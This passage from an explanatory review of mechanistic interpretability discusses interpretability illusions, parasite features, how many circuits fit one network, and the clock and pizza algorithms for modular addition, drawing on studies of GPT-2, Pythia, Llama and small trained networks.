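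Makelov and his co-authors then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives the drink. They searched an MLP layer, a block of units that processes each word position separately, for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second. Earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden activations are disconnected from its output. At the same depth, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

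Each swap's score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that it removed. At 100% the preference is gone, and above 100% the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| Part swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, swapping the learned direction has a large effect, even though swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminates most of that effect. In the residual stream, swapping the direction, the whole activation, or the direction without its disconnected part has similar effects. No direction there is strictly disconnected, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the main name-copying heads don't read. They concluded that the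 MLP direction is illusory and the residual-stream direction is faithful.

In one control, they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. They could still find a direction in that layer that changed the answer, and its effect was even stronger than with the trained weights. Because the weights were random, training could not have created this direction. They expect such directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

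They found the same pattern with facts, for example when a swap made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They consider these directions facts about how networks represent information, and think interpretability methods ought to find them.

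They first argued that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even the third unit of the copying network fails it. We can split that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping with the second part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is a fifth of the original effect.

This result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov's team rescaled it to length one, and the swap then gives 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, though they thought it would strengthen it. The test still fails in this network because the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so removing the disconnected part of either vector leaves a vector along that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2,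 where the MLP layer's output has 768 dimensions.

Their second argument is that the copying network can be accurately described in more than one way. Its output is also the sum of three contributions: $x$ from the diagonal $(1,1,0)$, $-x$ from the other diagonal $(1,-1,0)$, and $x$ from the third unit. For an input of 1, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Replacing the first diagonal's contribution with its value for an input of 5 changes the output to 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, two copies of the number normally cancel, and the swap changes one of them.

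Makelov's team had already conceded that the choice between these descriptions is arbitrary in the copying network. They thought a real model's division into components makes the choice less arbitrary. They also found it implausible that nearly every MLP layer along a path would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

Wu's team also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpreted as a failure to find any relevant structure. A swap that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov's team had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without being able to change the answer. The experiment on facts is easier to criticize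 because each direction was fitted to and tested on the same pair of facts.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two teams using "faithful" differently. Makelov's team calls a direction faithful if the model uses it to represent the concept in its own computation. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanism, so they have to argue from several kinds of evidence. Wu's team calls an algorithm faithful to the extent that it predicts what the network does under intervention, so an algorithm with an IIA of 100% is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed.

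The diagonal in the copying network meets the second standard perfectly, since swapping along it always makes the network output the source's number. The network may still never rely on the diagonal. The second standard is easier to measure, but a mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify which internal states carry the algorithm's values, so it must meet the first standard too.

### Parasite features

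*Parasite Features* extends the argument to directions that a network may use for other purposes. A discriminative direction separates a layer's states into two groups by some property of the input, such as the subject's gender. A steering direction changes the output predictably, for instance from a singular to a plural verb. An alignment map may combine two such directions so that the network appears to implement an algorithm. If the directions are causally independent in the network, Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

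Makelov's illusions are a special case of parasite features, in which the discriminative direction is disconnected from the output and the steering direction does not vary during normal operation.

"Causally independent" is the hard part of the definition, and Sutter's team don't define it formally. They suggest two conditions, either of which should usually be enough. One is that the two properties are unrelated in the training data, as a subject's gender and a verb's number are in English. The other is that the two directions don't interact in the network, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary between outputs on the steering direction.

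They prove that an invertible linear map can join the two directions under three conditions:

1. **Steering.** The output is of one kind whenever the state's component along the steering direction is above a threshold $t$, and of the other kind whenever it is below $-t$.
2. **Discrimination.** The component along the discriminative direction is above $c$ for every input in one group and below $-c$ for every input in the other.
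3. **Separation.** The two directions are not parallel, and

$$\frac{g}{r} > \frac{m+t}{2c}.$$

Here $m$ is the largest absolute value of any normal state's component along the steering direction, and $g$ is the smallest distance between any such component and a threshold. The spread $r$ is the largest difference between two inputs of the same group along the discriminative direction.

The inequality arises because a linear map can amplify differences. It can take the difference between source and base along one direction, multiply it by a gain $k$, and move the state by the result along the other direction. Inputs from different groups differ by more than $2c$. To push any state past the far threshold, the move must be at least $m+t$, so a gain above $(m+t)/2c$ is enough. Inputs from the same group differ by at most $r$, and swapping between them must not move a state across a threshold,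 so the gain must stay below $g/r$. The third condition ensures that some gain meets both requirements. For example, if $c = 1$, $t = 1$, $m = 0.5$, $g = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, any gain between 0.75 and 2.5 works.

The proof also assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's answers, as it does when the task is addition and the network adds correctly. For two inputs from the same group, the proof shows that the swap doesn't change the output, so the result matches the algorithm only if the original output did. In the example with the man and the woman, replacing one woman's state with another's leaves the output as "is", although the absurd rule predicts "are".

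A rotation can also produce a parasite feature, but only under stricter conditions, because it reads and writes along the same unit vector and so cannot amplify. With a vector halfway between the two directions, the state moves along the steering direction by half the difference in discrimination plus half the difference in steering. The proof therefore requires $c > m+t$, meaning the groups must be far apart compared with the distance the state has to move. It also requires $r$ plus the largest same-group difference along the steering direction to be less than $2g$. The numbers above do not meet the first requirement, because $c$ is 1 and $m+t$ is 1.5.

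### A gender rule and a carried digit

Sutter's team tested the absurd gender rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters. Their prompts had singular subjects, such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". Their alignment map rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to the first two coordinates, which allows only slightly more freedom than a rotation. They then swapped the first coordinate. They trained the alignment map on 400 sentence pairs to make feminine sources produce plural verbs, and to leave the verb unchanged when both subjects had the same gender.

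On 50 new pairs, swaps strongly changed the model's preference between singular and plural verbs in many layers. Plain rotations had a weaker, less consistent effect, but in GPT-2 Medium a rotation did about as well as the more flexible map. At its best layer, the rotation typically multiplied the odds of the verb the rule predicts by about 12. Restricting the map to rotations therefore doesn't reliably protect against false features.

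Nobody would believe the gender rule, so finding it does little harm. The team's other main case is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. In their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues propose that a model adding two-digit numbers has a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so the algorithm carries a one and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11, there is no carry. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the first problem's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

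Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these problems correctly, but researchers using rotations had failed to align its activations with the carry variable. The slightly more flexible map succeeded at layer 20, so rotations may have been too limited to find a real variable.

Sutter's team tested that interpretation by training the same kind of map to do something arithmetically meaningless: make adding or removing a carry change the answer by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Since the method works even for these meaningless changes, its success with 10 is poor evidence that the model uses this subspace to carry. These results don't prove that the match with 10 is false, because a flexible method can also fit a true hypothesis.

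### Where the ordinary inputs lie

The map acts on only two coordinates, so the researchers could chart the whole plane. For each point, they took a random test prompt, moved its state to that point and recorded how the output changed.

For the gender rule, masculine and feminine prompts formed separate clusters along one diagonal, in a region where the output did not change. The verb became plural only when the state moved along the other diagonal. In the carry plane, problems with and without a carry likewise separated along one diagonal, while moving along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10.

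For comparison, the team trained the same kind of map on genuine number agreement, where "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". This time, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb forms, so the direction that separated the inputs could also change the output.

Sutter's team emphasise that the two directions are at right angles in the parasitic cases, but a linear map can change angles by stretching the plane, so the angle may partly depend on the map. A better test is whether ordinary prompts lie in the region that produces their own output, because an invertible map moves a region and the points in it together. However, the comparison rests on one genuine feature, and a real variable that combines with others in a complicated way might give a less clear result.

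### Removing the subspace

If Llama depends on the carry subspace, removing it should damage addition. The researchers deleted the state's component in this two-dimensional plane and let the model continue. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Repeating the test with ten random planes of the same size gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a reported variation of 0.13 percentage points.

The loss is tiny compared with what losing the carry would cause. If all digits are equally common, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits need a carry, so a model that never carried would get 45% of the problems wrong. The model can therefore get the carry from somewhere other than the plane. The plane may still contribute, since the gap from the random average is more than twice the reported variation.

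This result doesn't establish that Llama doesn't normally use the plane, because a network can compensate for damage. Llama might normally use the plane and switch to a second copy of the carry when the plane is deleted, much as GPT-2 small relied on other heads when Wang and colleagues disabled its name-copying heads. A researcher could look for compensation by recording the activity of later components before and after the deletion. If their activity doesn't change and the answer is still right, a backup is less likely.

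A large loss would not have shown that the carry variable was real. In the example with the man and the woman, the gender rule is false, but deleting both units would still ruin the model's ability to use "are" with plural subjects, because the second unit controls the verb. Sutter's team could not run a useful version of this test on the gender rule in Pythia, because the model doesn't follow that rule.

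### Comparing a part with the whole

Another check compares the effect of swapping in part of the source's state with the effect of swapping in the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the whole state involves no learning, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that location. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts approximately add up to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the remaining parts is in the opposite direction.

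In the example with the man and the woman, swapping along the diagonal raises the verb unit by 1. Swapping along the other diagonal, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, lowers it by 1. Swapping the whole state does both, so the verb unit doesn't change.

They measured this in six small language models on many tasks, mostly about grammar. Distributed alignment search had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 places they tested. One of these places was the word "cherished" in a film review, at layer 10 of one model. Copying the whole state there moved the model's verdict on the film 9% as far as changing the entire review did, while copying a learned direction moved it 86% as far. At 4,300 other places, a learned direction changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence.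 Most of these effects were small.

Much of the excess came from the training objective, which rewards a direction for changing the output as much as possible. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

A larger effect than the whole state's does not by itself prove that a direction is false. The residual-stream direction that Makelov's team validated had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Conversely, the misleading diagonal in the copying network passes this check, because it and the whole state both give 5. The check also requires pairs on which the algorithm predicts the source's own answer, so it can't be applied directly to the carry example. There, copying the whole state from 18 + 11 should produce 29, but the algorithm predicts 81.

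### Which rivalries the checks resolve

The checks are most useful for deciding whether a variable is in a particular part of the network or the alignment map created the effect. For the MLP layer in GPT-2 small, the second explanation is much better supported. Copying the whole layer doesn't weaken the right answer, most of the learned direction's effect depends on a disconnected part, and the same effect can be produced with random weights. For the carry plane in Llama, the results from the meaningless versions of the task, the position of the ordinary prompts and the deletion also favour the second explanation, though each leaves some doubt.

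Discrediting a location does not refute the algorithm. Llama may still compute a carry and store it elsewhere or non-linearly, as Sutter's team acknowledge, so choosing between an algorithm that carries and one that doesn't requires evidence about how the model does arithmetic. The checks also cannot show whether a layer with no overall effect contains nothing relevant or contains two signals that cancel. Both descriptions of the copying network predict the same result for every swap, and the argument against cancellation in GPT-2 is that it is implausible. Two rival algorithms may both pass all these checks if both assign their variables to directions that the network uses in normal operation. Telling them apart then requires an input or a swap for which they predict different outputs.

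## How many explanations fit one network

Counting the explanations that fit a network requires testing every candidate, which is possible only if the network is tiny. Méloux and colleagues did this with networks trained to compute XOR and other logic gates.

### Trying every explanation

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR perfectly. They looked for explanations in both of the usual ways, starting from the "where" and from the "what".

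For the first search, they listed every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that links the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR without error. They then looked for algorithms in each of the 85, working forward layer by layer. A logic gate could describe a unit if some cut-off on the unit's activation separated the gate's 0s from its 1s. They counted every choice of gates that worked all the way to the output as an interpretation. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

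The second search tested just two candidate algorithms, placing each algorithm's variables in every possible group of units. It found 159 non-redundant placements with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

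By contrast, the number of explanations per gate fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute more gates at once from the same two inputs, going from one gate to four. Beyond four, the change was not statistically significant. They had expected the decrease because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity. A language model performs a huge number of tasks but is also far larger, and these experiments don't show whether the number of tasks or the size of the network has the stronger effect at that scale.

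Changing the training made less difference. Training to a much lower error modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted but not the number of places where each one fitted. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

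The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers have up to 128 units, too many to enumerate their circuits, but its last layers have only three units each. In those last layers, the team found 3,209 circuits that reproduce the network's output. Adding the complete early layers to any of these gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 such circuits. This is only weak evidence about larger networks, because the part they enumerated is as small as the logic-gate networks.

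### How many of them are rivals

Méloux and colleagues published detailed listings for a second XOR network of the same size, so we can check how many of its explanations really disagree.

They tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on this network, and four of them fitted, with twelve placements between them. Two of the four are

$$\text{NOT}(a \text{ AND } b)\ \text{AND}\ (a \text{ OR } b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{NOT}\big((a \text{ AND } b)\ \text{OR}\ \text{NOT}(a \text{ OR } b)\big).$$

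These use the same units, and the second just flips 0 and 1 in each intermediate variable. They predict the same result for every swap, so they are one explanation written in two ways. The other two formulas are also relabelled versions of each other. They compute XOR from the same gates, then redundantly combine the result with "$a$ OR $b$" again. The four formulas therefore reduce to two, and the twelve placements to six. Both remaining formulas build on algorithm A from the earlier XOR example, and none of the four uses algorithm B's intermediate steps.

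The placements differ in which of two first-layer units carries "$a$ OR $b$". They conflict only if each explanation includes the claim that no other unit does.

The same network has 59 circuits with 114,230 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one small circuit, which has two units in its first layer. Each unit has one activation level for the input 00, another for 11, and one in between for 01 and 10. Depending on which side of the middle level we put the cut-off, the unit computes either "neither input is 1" or "the inputs are not both 1". In half of the interpretations, the first unit has the first label and the second unit has the second. In the other half, the labels are swapped. But each unit roughly counts how many inputs are 1, and both labels simplify that count.

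Some interpretations differ only about states that no input can produce. One describes a unit in the second layer as "neither, or not both", while another describes it as a copy of "not both". Both use a cut-off of 0.777. They disagree only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false. An interchange intervention can create this state by taking 11 as the base input and copying the "neither" unit's activation from 00. The two descriptions then predict activations on opposite sides of 0.777. The search for interpretations used only ordinary inputs, so it could not separate them.

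The 24 interpretations fall into only six groups when sorted by the values they assign to each unit on the four ordinary inputs. These groups differ only in where they place the cut-offs. Swaps could test which cut-off the later units respond to, although those units might respond gradually and not be well described by any logic gate.

The totals greatly overstate the number of real rivals. Choices multiply, so ten units with two possible labels each would have 1,024 combinations. Adding an idle connection to a circuit also counts as a new circuit. But removing trivial variants does not always leave a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit doesn't either.

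### GPT-2 small under thousands of settings

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the result changes when researchers make different reasonable choices. The study tested GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (the John and Mary task). Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score each connection, what to replace a disabled connection with, how to measure success and how to decide the circuit's size. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

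European Union law motivated the study by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to document their systems' general logic. Mahale wrote a program that describes each circuit in a short standard statement of the kind a company might file. In the main analysis, the statement describes where the circuit mostly lies (early, middle or late layers) and whether it involves few or many components.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these circuits picked at random led to different explanations of the behaviour 73.2% of the time. The most common explanation, reached from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour comes from many components, mostly in early layers. The next, reached from 28.5%, was that it comes from a few components, mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

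Mahale then checked how much of the disagreement remained under stricter comparisons:

| Pairs compared | Share with different statements |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, statement names only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The measure of success was the most influential of the seven choices, but standardising it left most of the disagreement in place. Comparing circuits of equal size removed much more of it. The circuits also agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, so they contain information about the model.

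Differences in size also help explain the low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, with 2,492 circuits at the smallest size and 2,067 at the largest. A pair with one circuit of each size can share at most 0.1% of its combined connections, even if the larger circuit contains the whole of the smaller one. Such pairs make up 18% of the total. A 4% overlap is therefore poor evidence that two circuits contradict each other.

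Many of the circuits also barely perform the task. Accuracy rose with size from 51%, about chance for a choice between two names, to 95%. An explanation of a behaviour should at least reproduce it, so the smallest circuits don't count as rival explanations. At the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every circuit led to the same statement. But so did random circuits of those sizes, because a circuit that large includes nearly every component.

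Mahale's results are strong evidence that a published circuit depends on the researcher's choices. They are weaker evidence about how many good explanations GPT-2 small has, and they cover only one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can look different but work the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping a copying task fixed and changing only how common the words were. In this task, the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should continue with D.

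They sorted words into four bands by how often the words appear in the Pythia models' training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. For each of five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they extracted three circuits per condition, giving 75 circuits. The extraction method goes through a model's connections and removes each one if doing so barely changes the output.

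In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections, while circuits from different bands shared 36.6%. The gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models. It might suggest that the models process rare and common words using partly different mechanisms.

To test this, the researchers added the connections that appeared in only one condition's circuit to the core that all five conditions shared. These connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own, whereas connections specialized for rare words should mainly improve accuracy on rare words. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked.

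A test that can't detect different mechanisms would also give this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on an opening cue, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are this distinct.

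The team also swapped internal states between inputs from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, IIA was at least 94% and almost the same as for swaps within a band. However, they swapped the model's whole state at the last word position, in the layer where swaps worked best, which was always late (layer 23 of 24 in one model). By then the state may already contain the answer, so the swap could succeed even if the model had found the answer in different ways for different bands.

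A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, gave similar results without the swaps. Connections specific to one band transferred 94–99% as well to the others.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale considers whether the GPT-2 circuits are all versions of one mechanism, and argues that interchangeable circuits should succeed and fail on the same sentences. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on only about 60% of sentences, hardly more than we would expect from their accuracies alone.

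The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted agreed much more often, on 78–93% of examples in the four larger models. But those circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The circuits in both studies may therefore fail on different examples, perhaps because each leaves out different parts of the model. Unrelated errors do not show that the circuits succeed by different mechanisms.

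The two sets of results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one extraction method, chose circuit sizes at which the circuits still worked, and varied the words. Mahale varied the method and the size, and included circuits that hardly worked. A researcher could test whether GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for this task by running the transfer test on accurate circuits of similar size from Mahale's collection.

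Both studies imply that one extracted circuit is not enough to identify the mechanism. In the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of connections appeared in all three extractions from the same band. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the other extractions' data as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not determine whether the model has several independent pathways or whether the method keeps different parts of one redundant pathway.

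### Every subset of twelve neurons

An exhaustive search is possible in a language model if it covers only a small group of neurons. The company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answers "Simba" when 18 chosen neurons are removed. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked whether such a group is the only one that can change the answer. Yavuz used groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

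The questions had two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone (identifying the main character). Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the first step's answer in 28 of 32 cases, but the same replacement in 12 random neurons never did.

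The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, four, seven or eight neurons were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the model's preference.

These subsets need not represent rival mechanisms. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and each of the 12 neurons can take away 1 point. Any four neurons will then change the answer, so we can divide the 12 into three separate groups of four, although they all contribute to one sum. The effects of the neurons in the experiment did nearly add up in this way. Separate subsets also existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 points on the model's internal scale, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

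Another experiment distinguished two explanations of why a group of neurons matters. When Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the chosen neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because their values were nearly the same on every question. The neurons therefore seem to supply a constant signal that the model needs whatever the question is, rather than store which city is the capital.

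Yavuz used at most 11 questions per model in the two-step experiment and changed activations only at the last position of the prompt. The counts of separate subsets also rely on the model's preference between two answers, and Yavuz did not check what the model would write with each subset replaced.

### One wiring diagram, fifty trained models

Training the same network design again can produce a different mechanism. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined 50 trained versions of a model of the fruit fly's visual system. All 50 share the wiring between 64 cell types that researchers had mapped in real flies, and all learned to estimate motion in video. They differ only in their trained parameter values. Because the parts have biological names, a claim about a cell type refers to the same part in every version.

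In real flies, T4 and T5 cells detect motion. Dhawan silenced their output in each model and counted how many of eight test clips still produced roughly the original response. The count was at most two in 40 models, but six in two others. Most of the models therefore seem to need T4 and T5 to detect motion, but a few seem not to. The test is imperfect, because silencing these cells also removes 8 of the 34 inputs to the part of the model that outputs the motion estimate.

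Dhawan also searched for a small set of cell types that would preserve the direction preferences of T4 and T5. The search started with a core of 21 types and added one at a time. It succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after 3 to 15 additions. All 25 sets included the cell type Mi1, but much of the rest varied. The other 25 models may have such sets too, since adding one type at a time can miss combinations.

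The result also depended on the criterion for success. When Dhawan also required the cells in six of the models to respond at between half and twice their original strength, only two of the six sets still passed. Dhawan then removed individual kinds of connection from the sets for these six models, reducing the number of kinds outside the core from 71–164 to 13–31. At 455 of 615 steps, the choice of what to remove was too close to be numerically reliable, so another run could end with a different circuit.

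### Comparing algorithms without naming them

If each network has many possible circuits, comparing one circuit from each of two networks is a poor way to tell whether they run the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a test that compares families of networks instead. It relies on the principle that if two interpretations are equivalent, every network that implements one also implements the other.

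For two networks, the procedure is:

1. Make a variant of the first network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variant should still run the same algorithm.
2. Measure how accurately a linear map can convert the first network's activations into the variant's, and the variant's into the first network's. Do the same for the first network and the second.
3. Record whether the variant is closer to the first network than the second network is.
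4. Exchange the roles of the two networks, and repeat the whole procedure many times.

If both networks run the same algorithm, the second network is just another implementation of it, and the variant should be closer only about half the time. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons in which the first network is closer to its own variant, and $q$ the same share for the second network. The score, which Sun and Toneva call congruity, is

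$$1 - |p + q - 1|.$$

The score is 1 when $p$ and $q$ are both one half, 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants, and 0.3 when $p$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.8.

Opposite imbalances cancel in the formula. If $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0, the score is also 1, even though the variants are easy to tell from the other network in both directions. This could happen if one network's variants are all very similar and the other's vary widely. Reporting $p$ and $q$ separately would reveal the imbalances.

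To test the method on known algorithms, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first:

- One checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal.
- One sorts in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that the results are all equal.
- One interleaves the sorted list with its reverse, adds neighbours and checks that the sums are all equal.
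- One checks that odd and even numbers alternate. This works because two equal numbers would be neighbours after sorting and would break the pattern.

The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One checks directly whether any two numbers are equal, and then also checks the sums of neighbours. The other replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and looks for repeated counts.

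The researchers converted each program into a transformer and trained 100 variants with different sizes and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and only 0.01 between a sorting algorithm and one that looks for duplicates.

The intermediate score of 0.43 makes sense because the sorting programs share their first step. Whether they count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include. Sun and Toneva prove that we have to fix a level of detail in advance. Otherwise, any two networks with the same outputs would count as equivalent, because we could describe both as a single step from input to output.

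Sun and Toneva then applied the test to indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium use the same circuit for this task, while Pythia models of various sizes share a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing attention heads outside those circuits, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the families. Pythia-160M was more similar to GPT-2 medium than expected, as was Pythia-410M to GPT-2 small, and both exceptions are unexplained.

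For this application, researchers need to know which heads don't matter. Sun and Toneva point out that this is easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers only have to check components one at a time. But altering several backup heads together might change the mechanism, even if each seems unimportant by itself.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the model family. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in training data and design, so their activations could differ even if they ran the same algorithm. A stronger test would compare two models from one family that solve a task differently, or two models from different families that solve it the same way. If congruity tracks the algorithm, it should be low in the first case and high in the second.

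## Telling algorithms apart in networks that do arithmetic

Two networks with almost the same design can apparently learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes such a pair. Both were small transformers trained on addition modulo 59, in which counting returns to 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 = 11. Both learned to add without mistakes. Their designs differed only in the attention heads, which learned how to weight the two numbers in one network and used fixed, equal weights in the other.

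### Clock and pizza

Both networks store each number as a point on a circle. The number $a$ goes to $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$. The whole number $k$, called the frequency, sets how far apart consecutive numbers lie on the circle.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplication:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb.$$

A similar formula gives the sine. Each candidate answer $c$ then gets the score $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is right.

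The pizza algorithm adds the two points instead of the angles:

$$\cos wa + \cos wb = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}, \qquad \sin wa + \sin wb = 2\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}.$$

Half of this sum is the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint lies on a line through the centre whose angle depends only on $a+b$, and its distance from the centre depends only on $a-b$.

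On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 2 lies towards 1.5, and the midpoint of 7 and 8 lies in the opposite direction, towards 7.5. Yet both sums equal 3. The algorithm therefore has to treat opposite directions alike, as if it cut the circle into pizza slices and paired each slice with the one facing it. A network can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then approximately

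$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

A network whose units turn negative numbers into zero can easily compute absolute values, since $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Multiplication is harder, and Zhong and his co-authors thought that learned attention performed it.

The two scores differ only in the first factor, which is the same for every $c$, so both algorithms choose the same answer. But the factor makes the pizza algorithm's signal weaker for some pairs of numbers, while the clock algorithm's signal is equally strong for every pair. At the lowest frequency, $k=1$, the factor is 1 when $a=b$ and only about 0.03 when $a-b=29$, because the two points are then almost opposite each other.

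In a real network, which only approximates these formulas, such a weak signal should cause mistakes. Networks mostly avoid them by using several frequencies and adding the scores. Two numbers on opposite sides of one circle can be closer together on another. The network with fixed attention used frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for which the factors at a difference of 29 are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39. If the three frequencies count equally, the right answer leads the best wrong answer by these amounts:

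| Frequencies | Clock, any pair | Pizza, $a-b=29$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 alone | 0.006 | 0.00015 |
| 3, 17 and 44 | 1.06 | 0.20 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely at certain values of $a-b$. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The whole network made no mistakes, so this weakness could not be seen in its final answers.

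The networks differed in the scores behind their answers. The researchers took the score of the right answer for every pair of numbers and measured how much it varied among pairs with the same $a-b$, as a share of its overall variation. They called this share distance irrelevance. A low value means the score depends mainly on the difference, as the pizza formula predicts. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with learned attention.

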